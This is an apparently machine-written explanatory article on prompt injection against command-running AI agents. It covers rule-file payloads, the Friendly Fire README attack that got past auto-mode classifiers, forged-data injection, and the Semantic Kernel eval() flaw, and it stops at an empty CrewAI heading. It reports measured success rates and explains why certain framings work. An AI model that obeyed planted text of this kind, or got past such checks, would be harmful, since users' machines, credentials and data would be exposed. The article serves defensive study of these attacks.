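# Prompt injection against language models that can run commands and control infrastructure

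## How injected text becomes a command

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that continues text with whatever its training makes likely. An outsider puts an instruction in text that the model is supposed to process, such as a web page, and the model follows it as if the user had typed it. The name dates from 2022. For a long time the usual result was a wrong or embarrassing answer. Developers have since connected models to tools that search files, send email, run commands or change a company's server settings, so the same attack can now delete data.

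A model with tools of this kind is an agent if it runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and calling more tools until the task is done. Most of what goes wrong later follows from the design of this loop.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI works. Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for a developer's own machine. A user types a request, for example to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The agent software adds the request to a longer text, the prompt, which also contains standing instructions, the location of the agent's working folder and a description of each available tool. One tool is the shell, which runs text commands on the computer. Its description lists the fields the model can fill in, including the command, the folder and a time limit.

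Software then converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces further tokens, and the software turns these back into text. That text is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In Bolin's example, the model outputs a call to the shell with a command that prints the README. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude models only emit a request, and other code carries out the operation. Likewise, the Codex software runs the command here, appends the README's contents to the prompt and sends the lengthened prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message to the user and the turn ends.

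Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which Bolin values because it saves computation. A sentence that entered through a file at the third step is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, and when the user makes their next request, unless the software has condensed the conversation.

Every command also runs with somebody's authority. A shell command runs under the account of the person who started the agent. A tool that connects to a cloud provider presents a credential, a secret such as a token or key that lets its holder act on a system. The receiving computer checks the credential and the form of the request, but it never receives the text that led the model to write the request. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, but tools that the user adds from elsewhere run outside it.

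Often the software checks little else before executing the request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of three kits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. By default, all three control which tools a model can call, but none checks whether anybody authorised the particular values in the call. In a demonstration with mocked payments, a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account passed through LangChain's ordinary route because the tool existed and the account number was well formed. In the terms used by *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the software checks syntactic validity but not semantic authorisation. Developers can add the missing check themselves, so the audit's findings apply to the defaults, not to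 every product built on these kits.

### One stream of tokens

When the README is returned, its text joins the user's request and the developer's instructions already in the model's input. The model receives all of it as a single sequence of tokens.

Developers do label the parts. Bolin lists four roles in descending order of priority (system, developer, user, assistant), and tool output has its own label. Companies train their models to give more weight to text from higher roles, an arrangement called an instruction hierarchy. But the labels are also tokens in the same sequence. Training makes a model likely to follow them, though no separate mechanism blocks a command because of where it appears.

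Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role labels matter inside a model. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that the probes could learn only to detect the label. Then they took a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning and wrapped all of it in labels that mark user text. The wording outweighed the label, and the probe still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being the user's text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeeded) rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

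In the same experiments, when a web page contained a plain command falsely presented as coming from the user, most of the models followed it in no more than 2% of trials, though one did so in 26%. Injections written to resemble a model's own reasoning succeeded in 56% to 70%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised familiar attacks without learning to tell who is speaking, which would explain why changing the style raised the success rate so much. They tested OpenAI models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier, so the percentages are no guide to the newest systems, but their explanation of the mechanism is more likely to remain valid.

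Training models to follow an instruction hierarchy lowers the risk without removing it, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field. The review also finds that researchers have tested these hierarchies mostly on models by themselves, seldom on deployed agents. Others have tried to change the model's design. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that, unlike a standard one, rotates the internal numerical form of every data token, so that the same word has one representation as an instruction and another as data.

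### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the model's input, typically to get around a chatbot's restrictions. The attacker is also the user, and has only limited gains to make. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in an email, a log entry, a code comment or other content that the model reads while working for someone else. The user is then the victim, and the attacker can do this without access to the system by writing anywhere the model will later read.

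Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect injection and built the first demonstrations. They gave OpenAI models mock tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. In one trial, an incoming email led the model to read the address book and forward the injected text, so that it could reach other people's assistants. In another, the model fetched new instructions from the attacker's server. In a third, the model saved part of the injection in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to read those notes, and then the attack resumed. They also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, and found that text in an invisible comment on the page open in the browser could steer the conversation. Bing's filter let through requests from a page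 that it blocked when a user typed them.

These demonstrations produced no success rates. The mock tools returned prepared content without accessing any real system, and a similar attack on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot was much less effective inside larger programs. Still, Greshake and colleagues anticipated where the danger would grow. When few models controlled any infrastructure, they called language models "vulnerable gatekeepers to systems infrastructure".

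### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers tend to recognise prompt injection as similar to an older attack called SQL injection. Most databases take their commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into a form directly into one of these commands, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or alter the whole database.

Prompt injection and SQL injection involve the same basic mistake, which is that a system executes data as an instruction, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The article gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so.

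The fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A parameterised query sends the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the engine can never interpret the text as a command. This works because a database engine already treats instructions and data differently. A language model does not; in David C's phrase, there is "only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to rank their instructions and marking passages as data all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and warns against products that promise to stop it.

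This is a judgement about current models, not a proof, and researchers are developing designs like *ASIDE* in the hope that it is wrong. But it matters in practice either way, because companies are already connecting today's models to their systems. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases and few owners had protected them, and better defaults came only after another decade of breaches.

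### The confused deputy

David C prefers an older comparison, from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It tells a story, nearly true by Hardy's account, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use in a file in a system folder, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that folder, including the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a customer named the billing file. The customer had no authority to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the debugging output overwrite the company's bills.

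Hardy attributes the incident, which involved no break-in, to the compiler acting for two parties with authority from each. It had no way to state which authority it was using for which file. He adds that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone expanded the compiler's permissions. Agents have a more severe version of this problem. If a team connects a harmless document summariser to a new tool, every document it already reads becomes more dangerous, even though neither the documents nor the model has changed.

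Hardy's compiler confused whose authority it was exercising, but *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that an agent's confusion is over what the user wanted, because a request to open a page and an order written on that page reach the model in the same form. Some researchers use Hardy's term more narrowly. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the standard case is an employee without access to the salary database who gets the figures by asking an agent that has access, which requires no planted text. David C and Mellafe Zuvic use the term more broadly, for cases where an agent uses its authority to carry out an outsider's instructions.

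Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of key that identifies one file and permits writing to it. The compiler would hold a key to its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer who could not write to the billing file would have no key to it to supply. This works because the compiler's programmer knows in advance which output is the compiler's and which is the customer's. An agent has to work out whose authority applies as it runs, from the text it reads, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage that confusion can do.

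### One sentence, three readers

A scenario adapted from Cloud Native Now's *Prompt Injection in Cloud-Native AI Is Now an Access Control Problem* shows how much that harm varies. An online shop's checkout keeps failing, and an engineer asks an AI system to find out why. The system retrieves the company's runbooks, the written procedures staff follow when something breaks. An outsider has added a sentence to one of them that gives deleting the checkout deployment, meaning the running service, as the fix for this fault. This sentence is the payload, the text an attacker plants for the model to read. It is polite, on topic and similar in style to the rest of the runbook, and in this scenario the model believes it.

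If the system is a chatbot that can only answer, the engineer receives bad advice. The engineer may follow it, but nothing happens to the shop until a person reads the advice and acts on it.

If the same model has only read-only tools, it can look up the state of the deployment and search the logs. It may also write a request to delete the deployment, but the cluster, the group of machines that runs the shop and that its operators manage as one, rejects the request, and the only trace is an error message. Read-only tools can still do harm. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that opening a web address can send information to an attacker if the attacker gets the model to write that information into the address. A different sentence in the same runbook could have exploited this.

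If the model has a shell and an administrator's credential, it can delete the deployment with one command. The cluster carries out the command because administrators are allowed to delete deployments, and the shop stops taking orders. In the original scenario, the planted text also includes an instruction to turn off the security policy that would have blocked the deletion, and an administrator's credential could well allow that too.

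The sentence was the same each time, and so was the model's error.

### What the cases have to test

This suggests that an injected instruction only has to describe something the agent can do. It need not be rude, violent or even odd, so a filter that searches for offensive text can miss it. Searching for well-known attack phrases does little better because, as David C notes, an attacker can keep rephrasing them.

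Some measurements already support this. Mellafe Zuvic reports a benchmark that gave models the same dangerous request in two forms, once crudely and once as a step the user's task required. The second form raised the share of trials in which Mistral Large attempted the unauthorised action from 3% to 46%, and for GLM-4.7 from 28% to 100%. The effect is not universal, since Latam-GPT's rate in Spanish fell from 24% to 4%. In a wider test of 27 models, the cheaper ones, which a company might well choose for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the flagships. These attempts took place in a test environment, and no money moved. Dong and colleagues used even blander text, in memos stating that a form required a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, when the stated policy ruled that out in most sessions. All five model configurations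 they tested copied such details into a tool call at least some of the time.

The other claim is that the agent's tools and credentials limit the harm an injection can do. David C's rule for estimating that limit is to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct control of those tools. The actual harm may be smaller, since a model may ignore the injection or fail to carry it out. The estimate must consider the tools together, because actions that are each authorised can cause harm in combination, as Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. An agent allowed to read private files and send email can leak the files, even if neither permission looks alarming alone.

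OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, divides the problem into two categories, prompt injection and excessive agency. Prompt injection covers input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, whether that output results from an attack, a mistake by the model or something else. OWASP traces this weakness to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and illustrates all three with an assistant meant only to summarise a person's email. A malicious message gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The attack would have failed if the mail tool had been unable to send messages, if its credential had allowed only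 reading, or if the user had had to approve each outgoing message. Shell tools are the extreme case of excess functionality, because a developer who adds one so that the model can save a file also gives it every other command on the machine.

In the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, prompt injection stayed first and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. The ranking draws on both expert opinion and incident records, which disagree sharply on prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says few clean exploits reach the public databases because security teams work hard to hold injection off. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, which sells protection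 for agents, says in OWASP's announcement of the list (2026) that opinion and records agree more closely on excessive agency than on any other entry. Incident totals cannot show how often planted text leads to an executed command, which requires cases in which someone has traced the whole path.

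## Coding agents that read hostile repositories

That path is easiest to trace on a developer's own computer, because a coding agent there can run shell commands and works on files that other people wrote. Developers routinely download strangers' repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and history, and build on them. Anyone who can change a file in a repository can put text in front of the agent. Researchers have tried this with text ranging from blunt commands to forged names and records that contain no instructions.

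### Orders in a rule file

Coding editors such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot load rule files, where developers specify how the model should write a project's code, such as which libraries to use and how to name files. Many developers copy these files from public collections. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a copied file also contains harmful instructions. The developer imports the file and asks for ordinary work, and the editor adds the file's text to the prompt.

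The researchers chose harmful actions to test from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders use, and from a library of small scripts that security teams run to check whether their defences detect each technique. From these they wrote 314 payloads covering 70 techniques. Each payload described an action in neutral technical language, without words such as "adversary" or "steal", and usually required the model to write the command itself. A fixed template presented the action as a mandatory first step and gave debugging as the reason.

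Their test program, AIShellJack, opened one of five open-source projects containing a poisoned rule file in the editor. It prompted the editor to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules, and logged every command for up to three minutes. Liu and colleagues had turned on automatic approval, so no person could stop a command. In Cursor's Auto mode, where the product picks the model, 66.9% to 84.1% of the payloads led to a matching command, depending on the project. The table gives the averages by type of technique, and some payloads count under more than one type.

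| Type of technique | What the planted text asked for | Payloads | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A first foothold on a system | 3 | 93.3% |
| Discovery | A survey of the machine and its files | 56 | 91.1% |
| Impact | Damage to data or services | 20 | 83.0% |
| Command and control | Contact with an outside server | 17 | 80.0% |
| Collection | Gathering files for later theft | 20 | 77.0% |
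| Execution | Running further code | 30 | 75.3% |
| Privilege escalation | Higher permissions | 38 | 71.5% |
| Credential access | Passwords, keys and tokens | 39 | 68.2% |
| Defence evasion | Hiding traces or disabling protection | 113 | 67.6% |
| Persistence | Access that survives a restart | 37 | 62.7% |
| Exfiltration | Sending data out | 9 | 55.6% |

Attempts to survey the machine may have succeeded so often because an editor runs similar commands anyway to explore a project. A command could count as a success even if it only partly matched the expected one. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action, so a strict count would be roughly a tenth lower. The researchers ran each test only once.

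In one payload, the attacker asked for credentials to Amazon's cloud service but did not say how to find them. Cursor searched the whole disk for the folder that usually holds them, narrowed the search to users' home folders, then listed what it found. An agent can keep looking when a file is not where the attacker expected, whereas an ordinary malicious script fails.

Attacks succeeded more often in some editors than in others. On the same project, Claude Sonnet 4 carried out 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. The lowest rate for any combination of editor and model was 41.1%, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A later article by the same team, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), calls the weakness a "fundamental architectural flaw" and not a bug in one application. The high rates in every combination support that view, but the 17-point gap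 between editors running the same model suggests that the software around a model can reduce the risk. The tests date from around May 2025, so the percentages describe earlier models and editors.

Liu and colleagues also varied the wording for 20 of the payloads. Between 15 and 19 attacks still succeeded when they changed the developer's request. When they removed the debugging excuse from the template, 17 attacks worked, but none worked when they kept the excuse and removed the claim that the step was mandatory. These payloads therefore depended on sounding like orders, perhaps because the actions had nothing to do with refactoring and the model had no other reason to take them. A model should also expect instructions in a rule file, so obeying a malicious one there is a less surprising mistake than obeying one on a web page.

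Blocking the terminal did not solve the problem. In a further 314 tests, the payload contained instructions for the editor to write the harmful command into the project's main program file. In 277 of them, the harmful code ended up in the project, where it would run the next time the developer started the program.

### A review that runs the attacker's program

An agent that reviews somebody else's library for security flaws has to read files it has no grounds to trust, because the review is meant to establish whether they are safe. It also needs a shell to build the library, run its tests and start scanning tools. If a person has to approve every command, automating the review loses most of its value.

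Companies therefore offer modes that need less supervision, such as auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the similar auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. In both, a classifier (an AI model that sorts commands by risk) allows the commands it rates as safe and pauses for a person to review the rest.

The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) presents an attack on this arrangement. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the institute, a policy research organisation, published the attack on 8 July under the name Friendly Fire. They added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and told the agent to perform security testing on the folder. The agent ran their program on the machine without asking for approval. This is remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands of their choice on someone else's computer.

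The deception is spread over several files, none of which looks alarming alone. A short passage in the README recommends a security-checking script to would-be contributors. The script mentions well-known code checkers, but it also runs the attacker's program, which is compiled, so people cannot easily read it. The attacker placed the source code of a harmless checker with the same name beside the program, so an agent that inspects the program finds an innocent explanation for it. Nothing in geopy itself uses the program, so conventional scanners have less to detect.

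According to AI Now Institute researchers, the agent reads the README, finds the script, examines the program and its supposed source, and concludes that running the script is part of the review. No file addresses the agent or tells it to disregard anything, and the README passage could appear unchanged in an honest project. Earlier in 2026, Claude Code had caught a much blunter injection, when the maintainer of a Java testing library planted an instruction telling agents to delete its tests and code.

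An attack through the README also avoids a warning that other hostile repositories trigger. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes TrustFall, in which a repository's configuration files start a program once the developer presses Enter at a prompt asking whether to trust the folder. Automated review has no such prompt. The program starts before any model reads anything, so TrustFall is a related problem more than a case of prompt injection. Friendly Fire needs no special configuration files, and almost every repository has a README.

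Milanov and Khlaaf built the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same files then worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on GPT-5.5 in Codex. When asked directly whether the geopy code contained injection attempts, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 found none. The newer Claude models were better at noticing signs of the attack but still ran the program. In some runs Sonnet 5 recognized that the added files were not part of the official geopy, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed a mismatch between the program and its source.

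The researchers who demonstrated the attack repeated it "numerous times, with success" but published no counts, so their work doesn't show how often it fails. The demonstration ends as soon as the program runs, and the public version replaces the original program with a harmless one. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reported no known use by criminals and noted that users had to switch on both modes themselves. Auto mode has been Claude Code's default since mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, so users no longer have to switch that one on.

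The developers have said little about Friendly Fire in public. It falls outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws, but Milanov and Khlaaf told them about it anyway and offered to help verify the findings. Neither company had answered questions when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. Anthropic did respond to a related attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. When asked to summarise a web page, Claude Code, running the newer model Opus 5 in auto mode, ran an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed.

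Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that no improvement to the models can remove the flaw. They advise organisations with safety-critical operations not to give untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that retraining will not fix the flaw but disputes that the attack rules out using AI for defensive work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks*, Mahammadli blames a particular setup, in which one process combines untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive machine, with only a classifier as protection.

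The experiment fits this narrower reading better. The Hacker News points out that the command in the tested setup ran directly on the host, without a sandbox. Milanov and Khlaaf reply that sandboxes have flaws too, citing two that researchers found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. Those flaws are a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone, but Friendly Fire did not try to escape from one. Its success against four models of similar age also does not show that every future model will be vulnerable.

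### Forged facts in place of orders

Agent data injection changes the facts on which an agent acts, while the agent still follows the user's request. The injected data does not recommend anything, unlike the README in Friendly Fire. Researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft described the attack in July 2026.

Suppose a developer hits an error that other users have already discussed on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. The developer asks an agent to read the discussion and apply the fix suggested by the maintainer, the person who runs the project. Specifying the maintainer's fix is a sensible precaution, since anybody can post a comment. The agent retrieves the comments together with their authors' names and roles. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues,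 2026) describes an attack in which a stranger posts a comment whose text imitates the end of one comment and the start of another, apparently by the maintainer. The model mistakes this single comment for two and runs the stranger's command, as if it were the maintainer's fix that the user asked for.

In both ordinary prompt injection and agent data injection, the attacker's text arrives inside untrusted data. When ordinary injection succeeds, the model acts almost as if that text were part of its instructions, whereas in agent data injection it acts almost as if the text were part of the data it has reason to trust. Developers have put much work into separating instructions from everything else, and far less into separating trusted data from untrusted data.

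Ordinary software keeps *T* and *U* apart with a parser, a program that divides text into fields by strict rules. For example, GitHub can supply comments in JSON, a format that uses quotation marks, colons and braces to separate fields such as the author's name and the comment's text. If a commenter types a quotation mark, the software puts a backslash before it, and the parser always treats a quotation mark after a backslash as part of the text. So nothing a commenter types can end the field and start a new one.

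A language model applies no such rule. It infers where a field ends from patterns it learned in training, so it is likely to treat a passage that closely resembles a new comment as one, even when a parser would not treat the punctuation as a boundary. With GPT-5.2, forged records succeeded in 41.8% of JSON trials when their quotation marks were escaped with backslashes, and in 38.8% when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks. Adding backslashes, a routine way to make hostile punctuation harmless to a parser, therefore offers little protection here. A convincing overall structure mattered more than the punctuation. Across six models, complete imitation records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of trials, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fields that formed no valid record.

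Choi and colleagues made the forged-comment attack work on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They also forged the agent's record of its own work. An outsider submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, and the developer asks the agent to review it and merge it if it is safe. The pull request's description contains a fake tool call and result, which make it look as though the agent has already fetched the code and found it harmless. The agent reviews this fake result and tries to merge the real change without ever reading its code. All three products ask for approval before running such commands by default, but the explanation on the screen repeats the false information.

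Agents that use a web browser have the same weakness. In one test, a product review imitated a "Read More" button and reused the number that the agent's software had assigned to the real "Buy Now" button, so when the agent selected "Read More", it placed an order. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which labels page elements with random codes that an attacker cannot predict.

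The six models answered questions about prepared data, such as who wrote the first comment. Their rates measure how often the answer contained the attacker's version, not how often a model took a harmful action. For imitation web pages, the rates ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, a wider range than for JSON. All six models date from 2025.

Choi and colleagues measured actions in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, files, banking and other services. They gave an agent running GPT-5.2 ordinary tasks and exposed it to 935 existing attacks that inject orders and 108 new ones that inject forged data. Without added defences, the injected orders succeeded in 0.2% of cases and the forged data in 49.1%. With defences, the success rate for orders was between 0.0% and 0.7%, while forged data still succeeded in up to 50.0% of cases.

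Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter trained to recognise injected orders, flagged 326 of the 935 orders and none of the 108 data attacks. AlignmentCheck, which uses a model to judge whether an agent's actions fit the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108. It sent the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. One would expect this if the actions fit the request and only the facts behind them are false.

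The near-zero figure for injected orders does not show that models are safe from such orders in general. Those 935 attacks come from a published benchmark, and Ye and colleagues found that models can learn to recognize familiar attacks without learning to tell who is speaking. Rehberger's result also suggests that models remain vulnerable. The comparison does show that protection against one attack carries over poorly to the other.

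Another defence, stripping suspicious punctuation from untrusted fields, cut the attack success rate on JSON to 3% or less, but it also damaged web links and file paths, and the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from above 81% to around 70%. Adding a random code to each field name lowered the attack success rate in the simulated workplace from 49.1% to 28.7% and left ordinary performance nearly intact. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false entry to a list, such as an invented payment in an account history, which the agent then included in a total even though the entry lacked the code.

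An attacker also has to know the format an agent uses to store its data. Anyone can look this up for open-source tools. Formats that exist only on a company's servers are harder to get, though Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that the team had tricked GPT, Claude and Gemini models into revealing theirs. According to Choi, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all confirmed that the attack is valid, but Choi had not heard of any released or planned fix. There were no public reports of criminals using the attack.

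### What a detector can look for

A filter that searches for orders has a fair chance of stopping AIShellJack's rule files. The payloads lost nearly all their effect when the harmful step was no longer described as mandatory, so a filter that forced attackers to drop such language would have stopped most of them. The same filter would find only a recommendation in Friendly Fire, and blocking every README that recommends a script would block a large share of legitimate projects. Agent data injection may not contain any orders for the filter to detect.

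Where malicious text appears can matter as much as its wording. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same malicious text in a file, a log and an error message returned by something the agent ran. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack success rate was 8.9% for the file, 35.6% for the log and 93.3% for the error message. A scanner that sees only the text would return the same result for all three. Codex and Claude Code resisted several of the payloads that spelled out sensitive commands, but the attacks regained much of their success when the researchers rewrote the payloads as general diagnostic advice. General security warnings to the models did little, and strict rules made them refuse legitimate work.

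Comparing each action with the user's request catches a different set of attacks. Creating a new user account is not part of a refactoring job, so AIShellJack's commands ought to stand out. Running a security script during a security review does not stand out, and neither does applying a maintainer's fix. Checking commands one at a time can also miss attacks that are spread across several commands. *MOSAIC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that individually harmless commands can cause harm together when one changes a setting that a later one uses. These attacks succeeded in 96.59% of 2,525 trials on five coding agents.

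A more promising signal is the source of the agent's reason for acting. The Hacker News suggests watching for an agent that runs a script or program solely because of instructions in a README or other documentation. This would catch Friendly Fire, but it would also flag many legitimate installation instructions, so it is better used to prompt a closer look than to block the action.

To detect forged comments, a monitor would have to take the author's name from GitHub's own data, because the attacker has changed the agent's account of who wrote what. The strictest defence that Choi and colleagues tested also relies on records kept outside the model. It tracks where every piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with data from untrusted sources. None of the 108 attacks succeeded against it, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% without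 the defence.

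## Microsoft's Semantic Kernel: a tool argument that ran as code

A coding agent can run an attacker's command because its developer gave it a shell, but a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, let attackers run commands through agents that had no shell. The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, became public in February 2026. A framework supplies the code that connects a model to its tools, so a mistake there can affect every agent built on it.

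### From a city name to a command

To demonstrate the flaw, Microsoft (2026) built an agent that finds hotels. The researchers loaded hotel records into Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store, which holds data in working memory and can search it by similarity of meaning. They then gave the model a `search_hotels` tool, which takes a city name as its argument.

When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model writes a tool call with "Paris" as the city. The framework first discards the hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by similarity to the request. For the first step, it inserts the model's word into a line of Python code:

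`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

This line is a small function that checks whether a record's city is Paris. It is only text until the framework passes it to `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code.

Python treats "Paris" as data only because it is in quotation marks. The framework did not check whether the model's value itself contained a quotation mark, which would end the city name early and make Python treat whatever came next as code. SQL injection relies on the same mistake, but here the value comes from a model instead of a visitor filling in a form.

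Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen some of this danger and added three protections. The framework checked that the line was a single function of this type and rejected it if it contained any name on a list of dangerous names. It then ran the line with Python's built-in functions switched off, including the one that opens files.

The researchers wrote a value that got past all three. Their code sat inside a valid function, so it passed the first check, and the dangerous names it used were missing from the list. It also did not need the built-in functions. In Python, even a simple value links to its type and from there to other parts of the language. The code followed these links to a component that could load the tools for running system commands.

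Finally, the researchers prompted the agent to search for hotels with this code as the city. The model wrote the tool call, the framework evaluated the line, and the Windows calculator, a customary harmless stand-in for an attacker's program, opened on the machine running the agent. Microsoft reports that a single prompt was enough but gives no success rate. The model presumably had to copy the code almost perfectly, since a missing quotation mark would have caused an error.

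### Who could reach the argument

The attack worked only if the attacker had some influence over the agent's input and the agent used the search tool with the in-memory store and its default filter. Only the Python edition of Semantic Kernel was vulnerable, in versions before 1.39.4.

A public hotel-booking assistant would meet the first condition because anyone can type into it. An attacker usually gains little from direct prompt injection, but here a visitor to the site could have run programs on the company's server.

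An attacker who could not use the assistant might instead have planted instructions in a hotel listing to run a second search with the attacker's code as the city. The agent would have to read the listing in its search results, and the model would have to follow the instructions. Microsoft did not test this route and used a malicious prompt in its demonstration.

Some applications were vulnerable even without a model. In its advisory, Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker who sends a crafted filter to an application that accepts filters from its users. The advisory does not mention prompt injection. The catalogue entry, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), classes the flaw as code injection, a category much older than language models, and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft scored it 9.9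 but rated exploitation as unlikely and listed no known attacks in March 2026. The severity score reflects how easy and damaging an attack would be, not how likely it is.

### Repairing the framework without repairing the model

In the demonstration, the model wrote an attacker's code where a city name belonged, and the framework ran it. Microsoft attributes the vulnerability entirely to the framework, arguing that the model did its job of turning language into a tool call.

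The second fault was an ordinary bug, and Microsoft's developers could fix it because they knew that a filter has to compare values and combine the results but never has to start a program. The new version mostly works by listing the few things a filter may contain, while the old one relied on someone thinking of every dangerous name in advance. It permits only short lists of code structures and functions, and the only freestanding name it accepts is the one that stands for the record. It also blocks the attributes that lead from one Python type to another. Developers who use Semantic Kernel only have to upgrade to version 1.39.4 or later, without redesigning their agents.

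Microsoft describes these checks as examining the line of code after the model's value is inserted. A parameterised query is stricter because it keeps the value separate from the code. This difference can matter even when an attacker can't run programs. Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) describes a flaw in the Spring AI framework, which failed to escape values properly when translating filters for various databases. An attacker could alter the query and so perhaps see records that the filter should have excluded.

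Upgrading also does not show whether somebody used the flaw earlier. Microsoft advises companies to check for unexpected programs started by the agent's process during the whole period they ran a vulnerable version. This check should work better for a hotel finder, which has no reason to open a command prompt, than for a coding agent, which may do so hundreds of times a day.

The upgrade does not fix the first fault, because it does not change the model. The same prompt could still lead the model to put code in the city field, though the framework would no longer run it. The model could also still follow an instruction to search for the wrong city, or to use another tool in a way that tool allows. If the developer later let the agent cancel bookings, an attacker could try to make it cancel one, and a code filter would not block the request because it would contain no code.

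Newer models have not removed this fault. In April 2026, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) reported that models carried out commands planted in cloud logs at rates from 0% to 86.2%. In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). Some models now resist particular attacks well, but developers cannot write a rule that makes a model resist all of them, whereas Microsoft's developers could write one for a filter.

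Other software has had the second fault without the first. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes products that ran tool calls no model had written. In Amazon's AgentCore service, a logged-in user could add data formatted as a tool call to the end of a request, and the service would run the tool without consulting the model. The request therefore bypassed safety training and content filters.

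Amazon fixed the service by the end of July. Its open-source Strands framework still had a similar shortcut in early August, although a contributor had proposed removing it in April. Applications built on Strands are exposed only if they let outsiders supply or alter the structured messages that the framework processes.

### Four flaws in CrewAI

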